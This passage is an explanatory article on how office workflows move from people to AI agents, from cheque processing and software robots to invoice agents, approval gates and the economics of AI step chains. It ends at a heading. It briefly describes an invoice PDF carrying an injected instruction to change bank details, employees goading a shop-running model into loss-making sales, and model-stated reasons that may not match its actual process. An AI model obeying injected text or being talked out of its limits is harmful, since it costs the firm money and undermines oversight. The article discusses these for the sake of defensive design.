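# From human-system-human to AI-system-AI and AI-human-system workflows, and where people remain in the loop

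## What are human-system-human, AI-system-AI and AI-human-system workflows?

Most office work passes through software on its way from one person to another. An employee enters a leave request in the personnel system and a manager approves it there, or a receptionist logs a fault and a technician reads the ticket. These are human-system-human workflows. AI models can now take either person's place, so some work runs from one AI step through software to another (AI-system-AI), and some runs from AI through a person into software (AI-human-system).

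| Sequence | Start | Middle | End | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-system-human | A person enters or sends something | Software | Another person acts on the result | A clerk logs a complaint; a colleague reads it and phones the customer |
| AI-system-AI | An AI step writes to or calls software | Software, with no person between the two AI steps | Another AI step acts on the result | One model files a complaint under "late delivery"; a second model picks up the ticket and sends an apology |
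| AI-human-system | AI prepares a decision or action | A person approves, changes or completes it | Software records or executes it | A model proposes a refund; a supervisor corrects the amount; the payment system pays |

These labels are descriptive shorthand, not an established classification, and one process usually mixes them. A routine complaint may pass from one AI system to another, while a large refund in the same process goes to a supervisor. Researchers who study how organisations design and run their processes tend to describe a range rather than separate categories. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026), a position paper, argues that future platforms must support everything from human-driven to fully autonomous processes. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, treats both people and software agents as the main actors, each working within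 limits that the process sets.

A *system of record* is the software that holds the official version of a firm's data, such as the payroll database whose figure counts when a spreadsheet shows a different salary. An *exception* is a case that the normal process cannot finish, such as an expense claim without a receipt. *Escalation* means passing a case from AI or software to a person, as when the expenses software sends that claim to someone in finance.

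*Agent* is harder to define. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, notes that some authors use the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next. Weber adopts the first, minimal definition. For office work, the tools matter more, because a language model alone can only produce text. In this narrower sense, an agent is an AI model with tools for taking actions, such as a model that looks up an order in the sales database and emails the customer a delivery date.

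"Human in the loop" is used even more loosely. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, distinguished three meanings: AI assists a person, AI hands over to a person at key moments (to enter payment details, say), or a person reviews the finished work. In a stricter usage, a person *in the loop* must act before the process continues, as when a refund stays unpaid until a supervisor clicks "approve". A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, as when a supervisor monitors refunds on a screen and can stop one. An AI-human-system sequence has someone in the loop by definition, while an AI-system-AI sequence may have someone on the loop or nobody.

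### Swivel-chair work

Long before language models, people transferred information between software systems that could not exchange data. Office workers call this swivel-chair work, after the clerk who turns from one terminal to another. In *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, Bhasker (2026) uses the term "integration layer" for the person who takes information from one system, interprets it and re-enters it in the next.

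Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018), in *Robotic Process Automation*, give an example from their own employers. A university keeps separate systems for salaries, pensions, personnel, teaching, research and finance. When a professor moves from Eindhoven to Aachen, staff at both universities have to add, change or delete the same facts in several systems. A large university hires hundreds of people a year, and connecting the systems would cost more than the typing, so people serve as the "glue" between them.

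Re-keying is the simplest part of such work. The annual technology report from Bain (2026), a consultancy, lists others, including pulling budget figures from the accounting system and checking them against stock in a spreadsheet, interpreting a supplier's ambiguous email, and chasing an approver who has not replied. Copying a field needs no judgement, but reconciling records that disagree or working out what a supplier wants often does. This difference explains most of the later history, because early automation could take over the copying and very little else.

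People still do this copying by hand in some places. S&P Global (2026) describes finance staff who re-key settlement instructions (where to deliver cash and securities after a trade), have a second person check the entry, and phone clients to confirm that the instructions are genuine. S&P Global has a commercial interest in replacing this work, so it may overstate the burden, but the practice is not in doubt.

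### Straight-through processing and the long tail

The first concerted effort to remove people from the middle of workflows came from finance. *Straight-through processing* means completing a case from start to finish with no manual step. According to the textbook chapter *Straight-Through-Processing*, a transaction enters the firm's systems once, and automated interfaces carry it to every other system that needs it, so nobody keys it in again. In the mid-1990s, vendors of workflow software made straight-through processing a main selling point.

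Automation worked for fewer processes than hoped. A payment drops out of the automatic path if a bank code is missing, or if the sender has typed a request that the software has no rule for, such as "please credit urgently". Van der Aalst and colleagues explain the limit by how cases are distributed across types. As a rule of thumb, about 20% of the types in a process account for 80% of the cases, and automating those types is worthwhile. The remaining 20% of cases are spread over many types, each too rare to justify the programming, so people continued to handle them, even though they take far more time per case than the common ones.

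### Cheques at Cabot Bank

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes how this division of work developed at "Cabot Bank", its name for one of the twenty largest banks in the United States. A downstairs department processed the 2.8 million cheques that customers deposited each day, and an upstairs department handled the exceptions, about 3% of cheques. The exceptions were overdrafts, stop-payment requests, closed accounts, suspected fraud, and cheques large enough to need a signature check.

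Until the mid-1990s, a "proof machine operator" downstairs removed the staples, keyed in the amount of each cheque, added up the deposit and looked for the error if the total did not match the deposit slip. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed every cheque and software that read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the images. The rest went to a fast keyer's screen. This keyer looked only at the figures, and any cheques still in doubt went to a slower keyer, who compared the figures with the amount in words. Other staff prepared the paper or traced discrepancies. Software and three narrower jobs had replaced one broad job, and the number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53, according to the plain-language version of the study, the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002).

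The keyers' work already resembles an AI-human-system sequence, in which software tries to read each cheque, a person reads those it cannot, and software records the amount. The bank also had to decide how readily the software should reject a cheque. Rejecting too many legible cheques gave keyers needless work, while accepting too many misreadings left errors for employees or customers to find later, when correcting them took a lot of labour. The bank tuned the software to minimise the total cost of both.

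Upstairs, the new technology replaced boxes of paper with images, but clerks still made all the decisions. Autor and colleagues explain that this was because commercial software of the time followed if-then rules and usually reached a dead end in situations the programmer had not foreseen. Exceptions were largely situations of this kind.

Exception work changed more than deposit work did. Before the change, separate groups of clerks handled signature checks, stop-payments and overdrafts. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then try to stop them, and a single cheque could go to all three groups without any clerk seeing the whole case. The bank sometimes charged such customers both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee by mistake. When managers asked the clerks what to change, the clerks proposed dividing the work by customer account, so that one person handled all the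 exceptions on an account.

The bank rearranged this work before the cameras were in use upstairs. The number of people handling 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530, and was 470 a year after imaging arrived. Two thirds of the saving came from rearranging people's work and one third from the technology. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in constant dollars, and managers began to recruit college graduates. Other banks bought the same technology but kept the narrow jobs. The figures come from a single bank's managers, and the researchers had no comparison group, so the two-thirds share can't be assumed to hold at other firms. But the case does show that automating the routine work doesn't determine how people will handle the rest.

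### Software robots

The next attempt, robotic process automation (RPA), left the old systems unchanged. RPA software follows a script, clicking and typing on the screens of other programs as a clerk would. Because nobody has to rebuild the underlying systems, RPA is cheap enough to automate part of the long tail.

*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) studied an early adopter, a British mobile phone company. Blue Prism, which sold O2 the robots, sponsored the research. O2 gave the first robot a login and a password and used it for SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a new card. The robot completed so many transactions so quickly that the company's fraud team looked for an intruder. By 2015, more than 160 robots, counted as software licences, handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of the back office's total.

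The other 65% stayed with people, partly because of cost. O2 automated a process only if doing so would save the work of at least three full-time employees, and many processes took less than half of one employee's time. The robots also lacked common sense. When eager customers ordered the new iPhone several times, a clerk would probably have guessed that each wanted one phone, but the robot shipped them all. O2 had believed its rules for that kind of process were complete, but found that people had also been applying unwritten ones.

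Small changes to an interface can also break a script. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling failures in AI workflows, notes that a robot can stop working when a button moves or someone renames a form field, so the firm needs people to watch and repair it. In 2018, van der Aalst and colleagues hoped that machine learning would let robots adjust to such changes as people do.

### What language models add

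Language models extend automation because they can process material with no fixed format and choose the next step when nobody has written a rule for it.

The first matters because so much business information arrives as prose, scans and PDFs. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) cites an IBM estimate that about 80% of company data is unstructured like this, so RPA scripts largely can't process it. A language model can extract the supplier, date and amount from a letter with an unfamiliar layout. But it can also produce a plausible amount that is not in the letter, which a script copying a fixed field would not do.

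The second works through tools. As Weber describes it, the model's output includes a call, such as a request to look up order 4417. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result, and the model then generates an answer or another call. In the simplest designs, a programmer fixes the sequence in advance and the model fills in particular steps, such as summarising an email or routing it to the right department. In an agent loop, the model selects each step and determines when the task is finished. In both cases, much of the output goes to software rather than a reader, which makes AI-system-AI sequences possible. These include AI chains, in which several AI steps run in a row before anyone checks.

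Bain argues that rule-based robots fail on ambiguous or scattered information and that agents can now do the coordinating work between systems. Bain estimates that the American market for such software is worth $100 billion and that vendors have so far captured $4 billion to $6 billion of it. Microsoft, which sells agents, describes them as becoming "the primary operators of enterprise software", running in the background until a person has to review, approve or step in. Both companies stand to gain from a shift to agents, and neither statement is evidence of how far that shift has gone.

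A language model does not improve every step. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a scripted robot with an agent at logging in to a laboratory's website and downloading patients' breast-scan reports, which a Brazilian doctor had been doing by hand. Over two rounds a week apart, with 69 patients, the robot made the right choice about which documents to download 98.9% of the time and the agent 96.5%. The robot took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207, and each report cost 3 cents with the robot and about 19 with the agent. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, on the same patients. It ran on a small, older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, so a current one might well close the gap in accuracy. The website's layout also stayed the same throughout, which suits a script best, so the experiment could not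 test whether the agent would have coped better with a change. For stable, repetitive copying, though, a firm has little reason to pay for a model's flexibility.

The design determines what a person still sees. Weber surveyed 22 systems, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample, and found that products labelled "copilot" generally let the user confirm or undo each action. As vendors moved to the label "agent", the software began to plan and execute several steps and show the user only the outcome. Automated workflows fall in between, with optional checkpoints that stop every case or only those the software flags as critical or uncertain.

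In an opinion piece, Bhasker finds it ironic that these checkpoints put people back between systems after firms spent decades removing them, and that those people now face thousands of AI recommendations an hour. How many people are needed depends on the share of cases sent back to a person and how long each one takes. Even a small share can require many people. In the late 1990s, Cabot Bank needed 148 people to process 2.8 million cheques a night, and about 470 for every 65,000 exceptions.

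## How does one business process run under each sequence?

Suppose a furniture maker orders 200 table legs at €12 each, for a total of €2,400. The warehouse records the delivery of all 200. A week later, the supplier emails a PDF invoice for 200 legs at €12.60 each, or €2,520. The furniture maker's accounting software accepts price differences of up to 2%, and this one is 5%.

This example follows an ordinary procedure at an imaginary firm. Before the firm pays an invoice, software compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, so that the firm doesn't pay for goods it never received or at a price it never agreed to. Accountants call this a three-way match. The steps, data and records are the same in all three sequences, and only the actors differ.

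| Step | Data read | Record written | Check | Human-system-human | AI-system-AI | AI-human-system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The supplier's PDF | Invoice record | Known supplier, correct total, no duplicate | Accounts clerk | Entry agent | Entry agent |
| Match | Invoice record, purchase order, delivery record | "Matched" or "blocked" | Same quantity, price within 2% | Software | Software | Software |
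| Price query | Purchase order, emails with the supplier | Difference accepted or refused, with the reason | Somebody at the firm agreed to the new price | Buyer | Query agent | Query agent proposes, buyer decides |
| Payment | Accepted invoice, bank details on file | Payment and ledger entry | Bank details unchanged | Finance manager releases, software pays | Software | Software |

In the human-system-human run, an accounts clerk opens the email and types the invoice number, order number, quantity and price into the accounting software. The software finds the supplier on file, confirms that 200 times €12.60 is €2,520 and searches for an earlier invoice with the same number. It saves the record, runs the match and blocks the invoice because of the price. The case then stops until the buyer who placed the order opens the list of blocked invoices, which might be that afternoon or the following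 week. The buyer searches old emails and finds that the supplier announced a price rise in March and that a colleague in purchasing replied "fine". The buyer accepts the difference, and a finance manager releases the payment.

In the AI-system-AI run, an entry agent reads the PDF and submits the same fields. The software blocks the invoice at the same point, but the block now starts a query agent instead of adding a line to somebody's list. The query agent searches the emails and finds the exchange from March. Its next step depends on a limit that the firm set beforehand. If the firm allows it to accept differences of up to €150 where purchasing has agreed in writing, it accepts the €120 and the software pays. If the limit is €100, the software does not let the agent accept the difference, and the invoice stays blocked until a person looks at it.

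In the AI-human-system run, the query agent finds the same emails but can only propose a price. The process stops at an approval gate, where nothing further happens until a person agrees. The buyer sees the order, the invoice, the March emails and a button to accept €12.60. The buyer can approve, refuse or enter another price, and the software records the decision and pays accordingly.

Suppose the supplier had promised on the phone to keep the old price for orders placed before April. A buyer who remembers the call refuses the increase. The query agent has only the emails, and the increase is below its €150 limit, so it accepts and the firm overpays by €120. A money limit is the simplest rule for handing a case to a person, but it doesn't send this case to one because the case looks clear. Like the robots at O2, the query agent lacks knowledge that people had but never wrote down. Bandara,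 Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* that agents built without such knowledge break down in real conditions.

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* classifies processes by who performs each step and who decides which step comes next. By its definitions, an employee who registers an invoice does manual work even if a machine has filled in the fields. In the AI-system-AI run above, agents enter the invoice and query the price, but fixed rules still determine the order of the steps. If an agent decided whether to match, query or pay each invoice, the firm could no longer know in advance which steps an invoice would go through.

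### Calls and permissions

An agent can click through screens as the older software robots did, but it usually works through an application programming interface (API), a set of named operations that other programs can call. The accounting software's API might let the entry agent look up a supplier, create an invoice and attach a document. The model receives a description of each operation and its required fields. After reading the PDF, it generates a request to create an invoice, with the supplier's number, the order number, a quantity of 200 and a unit price of 12.60. The program that runs the model adds the agent's credentials and sends the request. The accounting software returns a record number or an error, such as "unknown supplier".

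*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small interface of this kind, which Microsoft built for a simulated market where AI agents buy and sell. An agent registers and receives a token, a string of characters that identifies it from then on. It then requests the list of available actions and the fields each one needs. With each action it sends, it includes its token, and it gets back a result or an error. Because agents fetch the list while they run, the operator can add an action, such as a refund, without rewriting any agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, applies the same idea more generally. It gives agents one standard way to find out what a system offers and to call it, so a firm needn't write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and program.

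The credentials also determine each agent's permissions. The entry agent's login lets it create invoices but not change a supplier's bank details or release a payment. If a fraudster sends a PDF containing the words "update our account number before paying", the model might well try to comply, but the accounting software would reject the request. Auditors have long wanted different employees to add a supplier and pay it, and separate logins preserve that division among agents. Similarly, in the simulated market, customers' agents can search and pay, while businesses' agents can only answer and make offers.

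Software that checks the amount will refuse €151 every time, whereas a query agent that has the €150 limit only in its instructions can misread them or be persuaded to ignore them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model ran a small office shop, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The model was an early one by present standards, but even with that model, a till that rejected any price below cost would have prevented those sales.

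### Ordinary software between two AI steps

Ordinary software handles the steps between the entry agent's work and the query agent's. It rejects malformed entries, applies the 2% rule (which needs no language model), and keeps the official invoice record. The two agents never exchange messages in this run. The entry agent writes to the record and the query agent reads from it, perhaps hours later, so an auditor can see exactly what passed between them.

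These checks catch only some of an agent's mistakes. If the entry agent misreads €12.60 as €126.00, the total no longer adds up and the software rejects the entry. But if the agent copies €12.00 and €2,400 from the purchase order instead of using the invoice figures, every check passes, the query agent never starts, and the firm learns of the error when the supplier asks for the missing €120. One remedy is to give the entry agent access to the invoice but not to purchase orders.

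### Pausing, resuming and logging

An approval gate is possible because the model's request and its execution are separate events. When the query agent generates a request to accept €12.60, the software that runs the process doesn't pass it on. It stores the request with the case number, the evidence and the steps so far, sets the invoice to "awaiting approval" and notifies the buyer. The model then stops running. The buyer can answer in ten minutes or after a holiday, because the stored record holds everything the process needs to continue.

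When the buyer clicks "approve", the software should execute the stored request, because a new one generated by the model might contain a different figure from the one the buyer approved. Before executing it, the software should repeat the match, since the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice or somebody may have cancelled the order during a long pause. Each payment also needs a unique number so that a process that crashes halfway and restarts doesn't pay twice.

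People have limited time for making decisions, and in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even for Anthropic's non-technical employees, reading all of their agents' output would take half the working week. A firm that requires human approval at every step will therefore either slow the process down or get approvals from people who have stopped reading.

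Each step also adds a line to a log. For the table legs, the log might show that the entry agent created the invoice at 09:02, the software blocked it a second later, the query agent proposed acceptance at 09:04 and the buyer approved at 14:31. Accounting software kept logs like this long before AI. With agents, a useful log also includes the model version, its instructions, the documents it read and each request and reply. The agent also needs its own login, because under the clerk's login its actions would be logged as the clerk's.

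Some firms also have the model record its reasons. These help a reviewer, but the model generates them like the rest of its output, and it may have reached its figure in some other way. The logged actions are more reliable evidence. Existing software can compare them with the process the firm designed and find, for example, invoices the firm paid before anyone approved them. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* proposes that agents use such findings to intervene in cases that are still running.

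### Arrangements of several agents

The two invoice agents work in a fixed sequence, which *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* describes as the most common arrangement. Its example is contract drafting, in which one agent selects a template, another adapts the clauses, another checks compliance and the last assesses the risk. A firm can put an approval gate between any two agents. The weakness of this arrangement is that each agent builds on the earlier agents' work, including their mistakes.

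In a parallel arrangement, several agents work at the same time, either on the same task or on different aspects of it. A technical, a legal and a business agent might each assess a product the firm is thinking of buying. For the invoice, two agents could read the PDF independently and software could compare their entries, much as some firms have a second employee check payment details. The comparison helps only where the agents make different mistakes, and two copies of one model may well make the same ones.

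One agent can also direct others. At its simplest, it only routes cases, sending a billing question to a finance agent and a technical fault to a support agent. A fuller version breaks a task into parts, delegates them and makes sure they are done in the right order, as when a travel-planning agent has other agents find the hotel and the flights.

The agent handling a case can also decide which agent gets it next. For example, an agent that has summarised a report might pass the summary to one that draws charts. The paper also describes looser versions, in which agents pass a support ticket around without a coordinator or pick tasks that suit their abilities. A firm that uses these can't know in advance which agent will have a case, so it can't attach a gate to a place in the sequence. It would have to attach the gate to an action instead, for example by requiring approval for any payment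 above a certain sum, whichever agent requests it.

The same paper also describes the reverse of human approval, in which a person does the main work and an agent checks it, as when AI monitors customer calls for tone and compliance. All of these examples are illustrative, and the paper does not compare the arrangements in actual use. It says only that the choice should depend on the process.

### A supermarket's supply chain

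*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial system built with a large supermarket chain. Several of the researchers work for consultancies or AI companies. In the manual process they set out to replace, category managers take sales figures from the tills every week or month and estimate demand in spreadsheets. Shop and warehouse staff check stock. Procurement staff calculate quantities, write purchase orders and email or phone suppliers, many of them small farms, to confirm deliveries. Coordinators at the distribution centre plan which lorry takes what to which shop. Staff often discover a late delivery only when a shelf is empty.

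Flowr assigns this work to six agents, which forecast demand, monitor stock, place orders, deal with suppliers, plan deliveries to shops, and detect exceptions. The agents mostly work in sequence, each passing structured output to the next, and they reach the chain's databases through MCP. Within each step, several models fine-tuned on retail data answer the same prompt in parallel, and another model compares their answers and produces a final one.

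A supply chain manager supervises all six through a chat program. The manager starts a workflow, reviews the forecasts, approves purchase orders and delivery plans, and handles exceptions, which arrive in order of urgency with a suggested response. Every order line includes a reason for the choice of supplier, and the system logs the agents' interactions. Bandara and colleagues write that no consequential action, such as confirming an order with a supplier, goes ahead without a person's approval. Their description of the ordering agent is less clear, because purchase orders go to the supplier agent for transmission and to the manager for approval at the same time. In a working system, somebody would have to decide which happens first, because a manager who reviews an order after the supplier has received it has only a chance to cancel it, which is a weaker check than approving it beforehand.

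The published instructions for the ordering agent are mostly fixed rules. The model has to multiply forecast demand by the delivery time plus a safety margin and subtract the stock. It ranks suppliers by a score weighted 40% on reliability, 35% on price and 25% on delivery time. It flags a product for human review if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. Ordinary software could do all of this exactly. When the model applies the rules itself, the manager sees a doubtful order only if the model flags it.

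In the sample output, the agent flagged two products. For basmati rice, the usual supplier's reliability had fallen to 0.71, so the agent chose another supplier that charged 10.9% more. Demand for avocados had jumped 52% because of a promotion. Both were worth showing to a manager. But the $30,203 order total already included both products, so a manager who approved the whole list at once would presumably have approved them too.

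The evaluation covered two of the six agents. Supply chain managers who had done the work by hand rated the purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and the delivery plans 4.6. The planned routes were on average 16% shorter than the manual ones, and in the published example four lorries drove 185 km instead of 221. Writing the orders had previously taken several hours per planning cycle, and the agent produced them in one run. These results suggest that agents can draft orders and routes that experienced managers find usable. They do not show whether the shops ran out of fewer products or threw away less food.

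### Agents that trade for people

In the invoice example, the agents worked for the same firm and wrote to the same accounting software. If the supplier also has an agent, the two sides have separate records and opposed interests, and neither can inspect the other's instructions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. People would then have to exercise most of their control before trading starts.

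In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, a purchase takes a few messages. The customer's agent searches for businesses and writes to some of them. A business's agent replies and sends an order proposal, which is a structured record of items, quantities and prices. To buy, the customer's agent sends a payment message that identifies the proposal it accepts. This message has no field for the amount, so the agent can pay only the proposed price. If the furniture maker had ordered its table legs this way, the dispute over €120 could hardly have arisen.

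The researchers filled the market with artificial customers and businesses, up to 100 customers and 300 businesses at a time, in two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the usual price of the items. A customer whose meal normally costs $20 therefore values it at $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gives a utility of $22, while paying $18 at one without it gives minus $18.

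With an ordinary keyword search, agents running on commercial models from 2025 did better than a shopper who took the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the extras. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When searches returned a hundred results instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

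All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two results are connected, because an agent with more conversations under way is more likely to get a poor offer early. The models are now old, and current ones may choose better. But when customers' agents take the first offer, sellers gain by replying quickly. A firm that buys through an agent could test whether it favors the first offer by delaying the offers or shuffling their order.

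Anthropic has run similar experiments with real people and real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. After that, nobody could intervene, and the agents did not ask anyone for approval. Anthropic says it does not recommend this arrangement for real use. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

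Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, it assigned some people its strongest model of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants did not notice the difference and rated fairness almost identically for the two models. Of the 28 people represented by each model in turn, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade with each other, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would fare against a seller determined to exploit them.

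In this market, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on whether it sold an item or on what it paid. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics earned about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview, before the bargaining began.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at how well an agent knows what its person wants. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and, after a chat of about five minutes about their reading, sent an agent to trade for another. They also ranked ten books, and for any two of them, the agent's ranking agreed with its person's 61% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, but Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people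 they represented. When Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model again made more difference to the negotiations than the instructions did.

When the buyer and seller are strangers, the seller also needs proof that the agent is allowed to spend the money. According to Bansal and colleagues, Google's Agent Payment Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, provides this proof with mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of authorisation. The signature lets the other parties verify who gave the authorisation and that nobody has altered the record since. A mandate can show that a purchase was within its limits, but not that the person it was bought for wanted the item. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent stayed within its budget and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

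## Why do firms give AI several steps in a row?

The furniture maker could have someone check the invoice record before the query agent starts, then check the agent's decision too. Two checks would catch more mistakes than one, but they take a person's time, which may be most of the cost of a step once AI does the work. If a person checks only the final result, the firm saves the time of the earlier checks, but a mistake at any step can now spoil the whole case.

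Economists have usually analysed automation one task at a time. In the standard model, set out in *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026), each task goes to whichever has the comparative advantage in it, a person or a machine, and the order of the tasks doesn't matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead treats production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete to produce one unit of output. In this model, it can be cheapest to give AI a step that people do better, because of the steps on either side of it.

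### One check for several steps

A person who does a step by hand spends t_M minutes on it. If AI does the step and a person checks it, each attempt takes t_A minutes of the person's time, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. After a failure the AI tries again, so the average number of attempts is 1/q:

cost of a checked AI step = t_A / q

A step that takes four minutes to check and that AI gets right half the time therefore costs eight minutes on average.

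Demirer and colleagues call a checked AI step *augmented*. An *automated* step has no check, and its output goes straight to another AI step. It takes none of a person's time, but in the model it can occur only inside an AI chain, and every chain ends with an augmented step. The chain succeeds only if each of its steps does. If the steps fail independently of one another, the chance of that is the product of their success rates:

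cost of a chain = t_A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The formula includes only the last step's checking time because the person checks only the finished output, then either accepts it or has the AI start the whole chain again. Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, the data scientist checks the report but not the data or the analysis. Adding a step to the front of a chain doesn't make each check longer, but it does make each attempt less likely to succeed, and over many steps this effect is large.

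| Success rate of each step | Chain of 2 | Chain of 5 | Chain of 10 | Chain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Running several AI steps before a check can save time even if the chain usually fails. Suppose a process has ten similar steps, AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and a check takes four minutes. Checking every step takes about 44 minutes, including repeat checks after failures. If the check comes only after all ten steps, the chain succeeds just 35% of the time, but repeating it until it succeeds takes fewer than three checks on average, or about 11.5 minutes of checking.

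In a long process of such steps, the formula gives the lowest cost per step with chains of nine or ten steps. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time, the best length is about a hundred, so cutting errors tenfold makes the best chain ten times as long. But a chain of either length fails almost two-thirds of the time, which is acceptable only if a failure is easy to spot and requires nothing more than another check.

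### A step that people do better

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the effect with three steps. The times below are in minutes.

| Step | By hand (t_M) | Checking one AI attempt (t_A) | AI success rate (q) | Checked AI step (t_A / q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the method is chosen separately for each step, steps 1 and 2 are faster by hand and step 3 is faster with AI, and the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes on average. If AI does all three as a chain, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565, and the chain takes 4 / 0.2565 = 15.6 minutes on average.

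AI now does step 2, although it fails at that step 70% of the time and a person could do it in about half the time a checked AI step takes. Giving step 2 to AI means more failed attempts, but it lets step 1 go unchecked. AI nearly always gets step 1 right, but checking it takes as long as doing it. If a person did step 2, the chain would break there, and somebody would have to spend 25 minutes doing or checking step 1. If the process didn't include step 1, a person would still do step 2, because steps 2 and 3 would take 10.4 minutes that way, compared with 14.8 as an AI chain.

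Demirer and colleagues prove this more generally. However much better people are at a step, the neighbouring steps can have costs that make it cheapest to give that step to AI. AI's success rate at the step itself still matters. Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, quotes Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, as saying that a single "super hard" task can undermine the entire operation. If AI succeeded at step 2 only 10% of the time, the chain of three would take 46.8 minutes, and the person would do step 2 instead.

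A firm can't settle such questions one step at a time, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps. But if a new task starts at the sixth step, the cheapest way to do the first five doesn't depend on how the firm does the sixth. A program can therefore find the cheapest arrangement quickly by working through the steps in order and reusing its earlier results. Getting the data is probably harder in practice, since the firm would need a success rate and a checking time for every step.

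### The order of the steps

Two processes with the same steps can differ in how much of the work is worth giving to AI. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a process has two steps that are hard for AI (each 6 minutes by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success) and two that are easier (each 8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, 70% success). Even an easier step takes 8.6 minutes with AI and a check, so a firm that considers each step separately should have people do all four.

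If easier and harder steps alternate, any chain would include a hard step, so people do everything and the process takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps come first, having AI do them as a chain takes 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16. The total falls to 24.2 minutes, and AI does half the steps even though it is no better than a person at any of them.

Burnham's article compares teaching with tutoring. Both involve explaining material and setting exercises, but a teacher prepares much of this in advance, in one stretch that AI could take over. A tutor goes back and forth with the student, whose replies would interrupt any sequence of steps given to AI.

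To measure this, Demirer and colleagues define a *fragmentation index*, which is higher when the steps AI does well are scattered through the process. They set the time for every check to 1 and imagine a planner who can foresee which steps AI will get right on the first attempt. The planner makes each unbroken run of successes into a chain with one check. Every other step is done separately, by hand or with AI, whichever is cheaper. The index is the average cost of this plan. If no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, it comes to

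index = Σ (1 − qᵢ) × min(t_M of step i, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁qᵢ

The first sum is the expected cost of the steps that fail. The remaining terms give the expected number of successful runs, each of which needs one check. Only the last sum, which multiplies the success rates of neighbouring steps, depends on the order. The formula subtracts this sum, so the index is lowest when reliable steps are next to each other and the sum is largest.

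Suppose a process has four steps that each take 2 units of time by hand, and AI succeeds 90% of the time at two of them and 10% of the time at the other two. If the two steps where AI is reliable come first, the index is 4.9 and the fastest possible arrangement takes 5.2 units. If reliable and unreliable steps alternate, the figures are 5.6 and 6.2. The index is close to the true minimum in both cases, but Demirer and colleagues can guarantee only that it lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times that minimum. That range is wide, so the index is better suited to comparing many processes than to estimating the time for one.

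### Why better AI can change little at first

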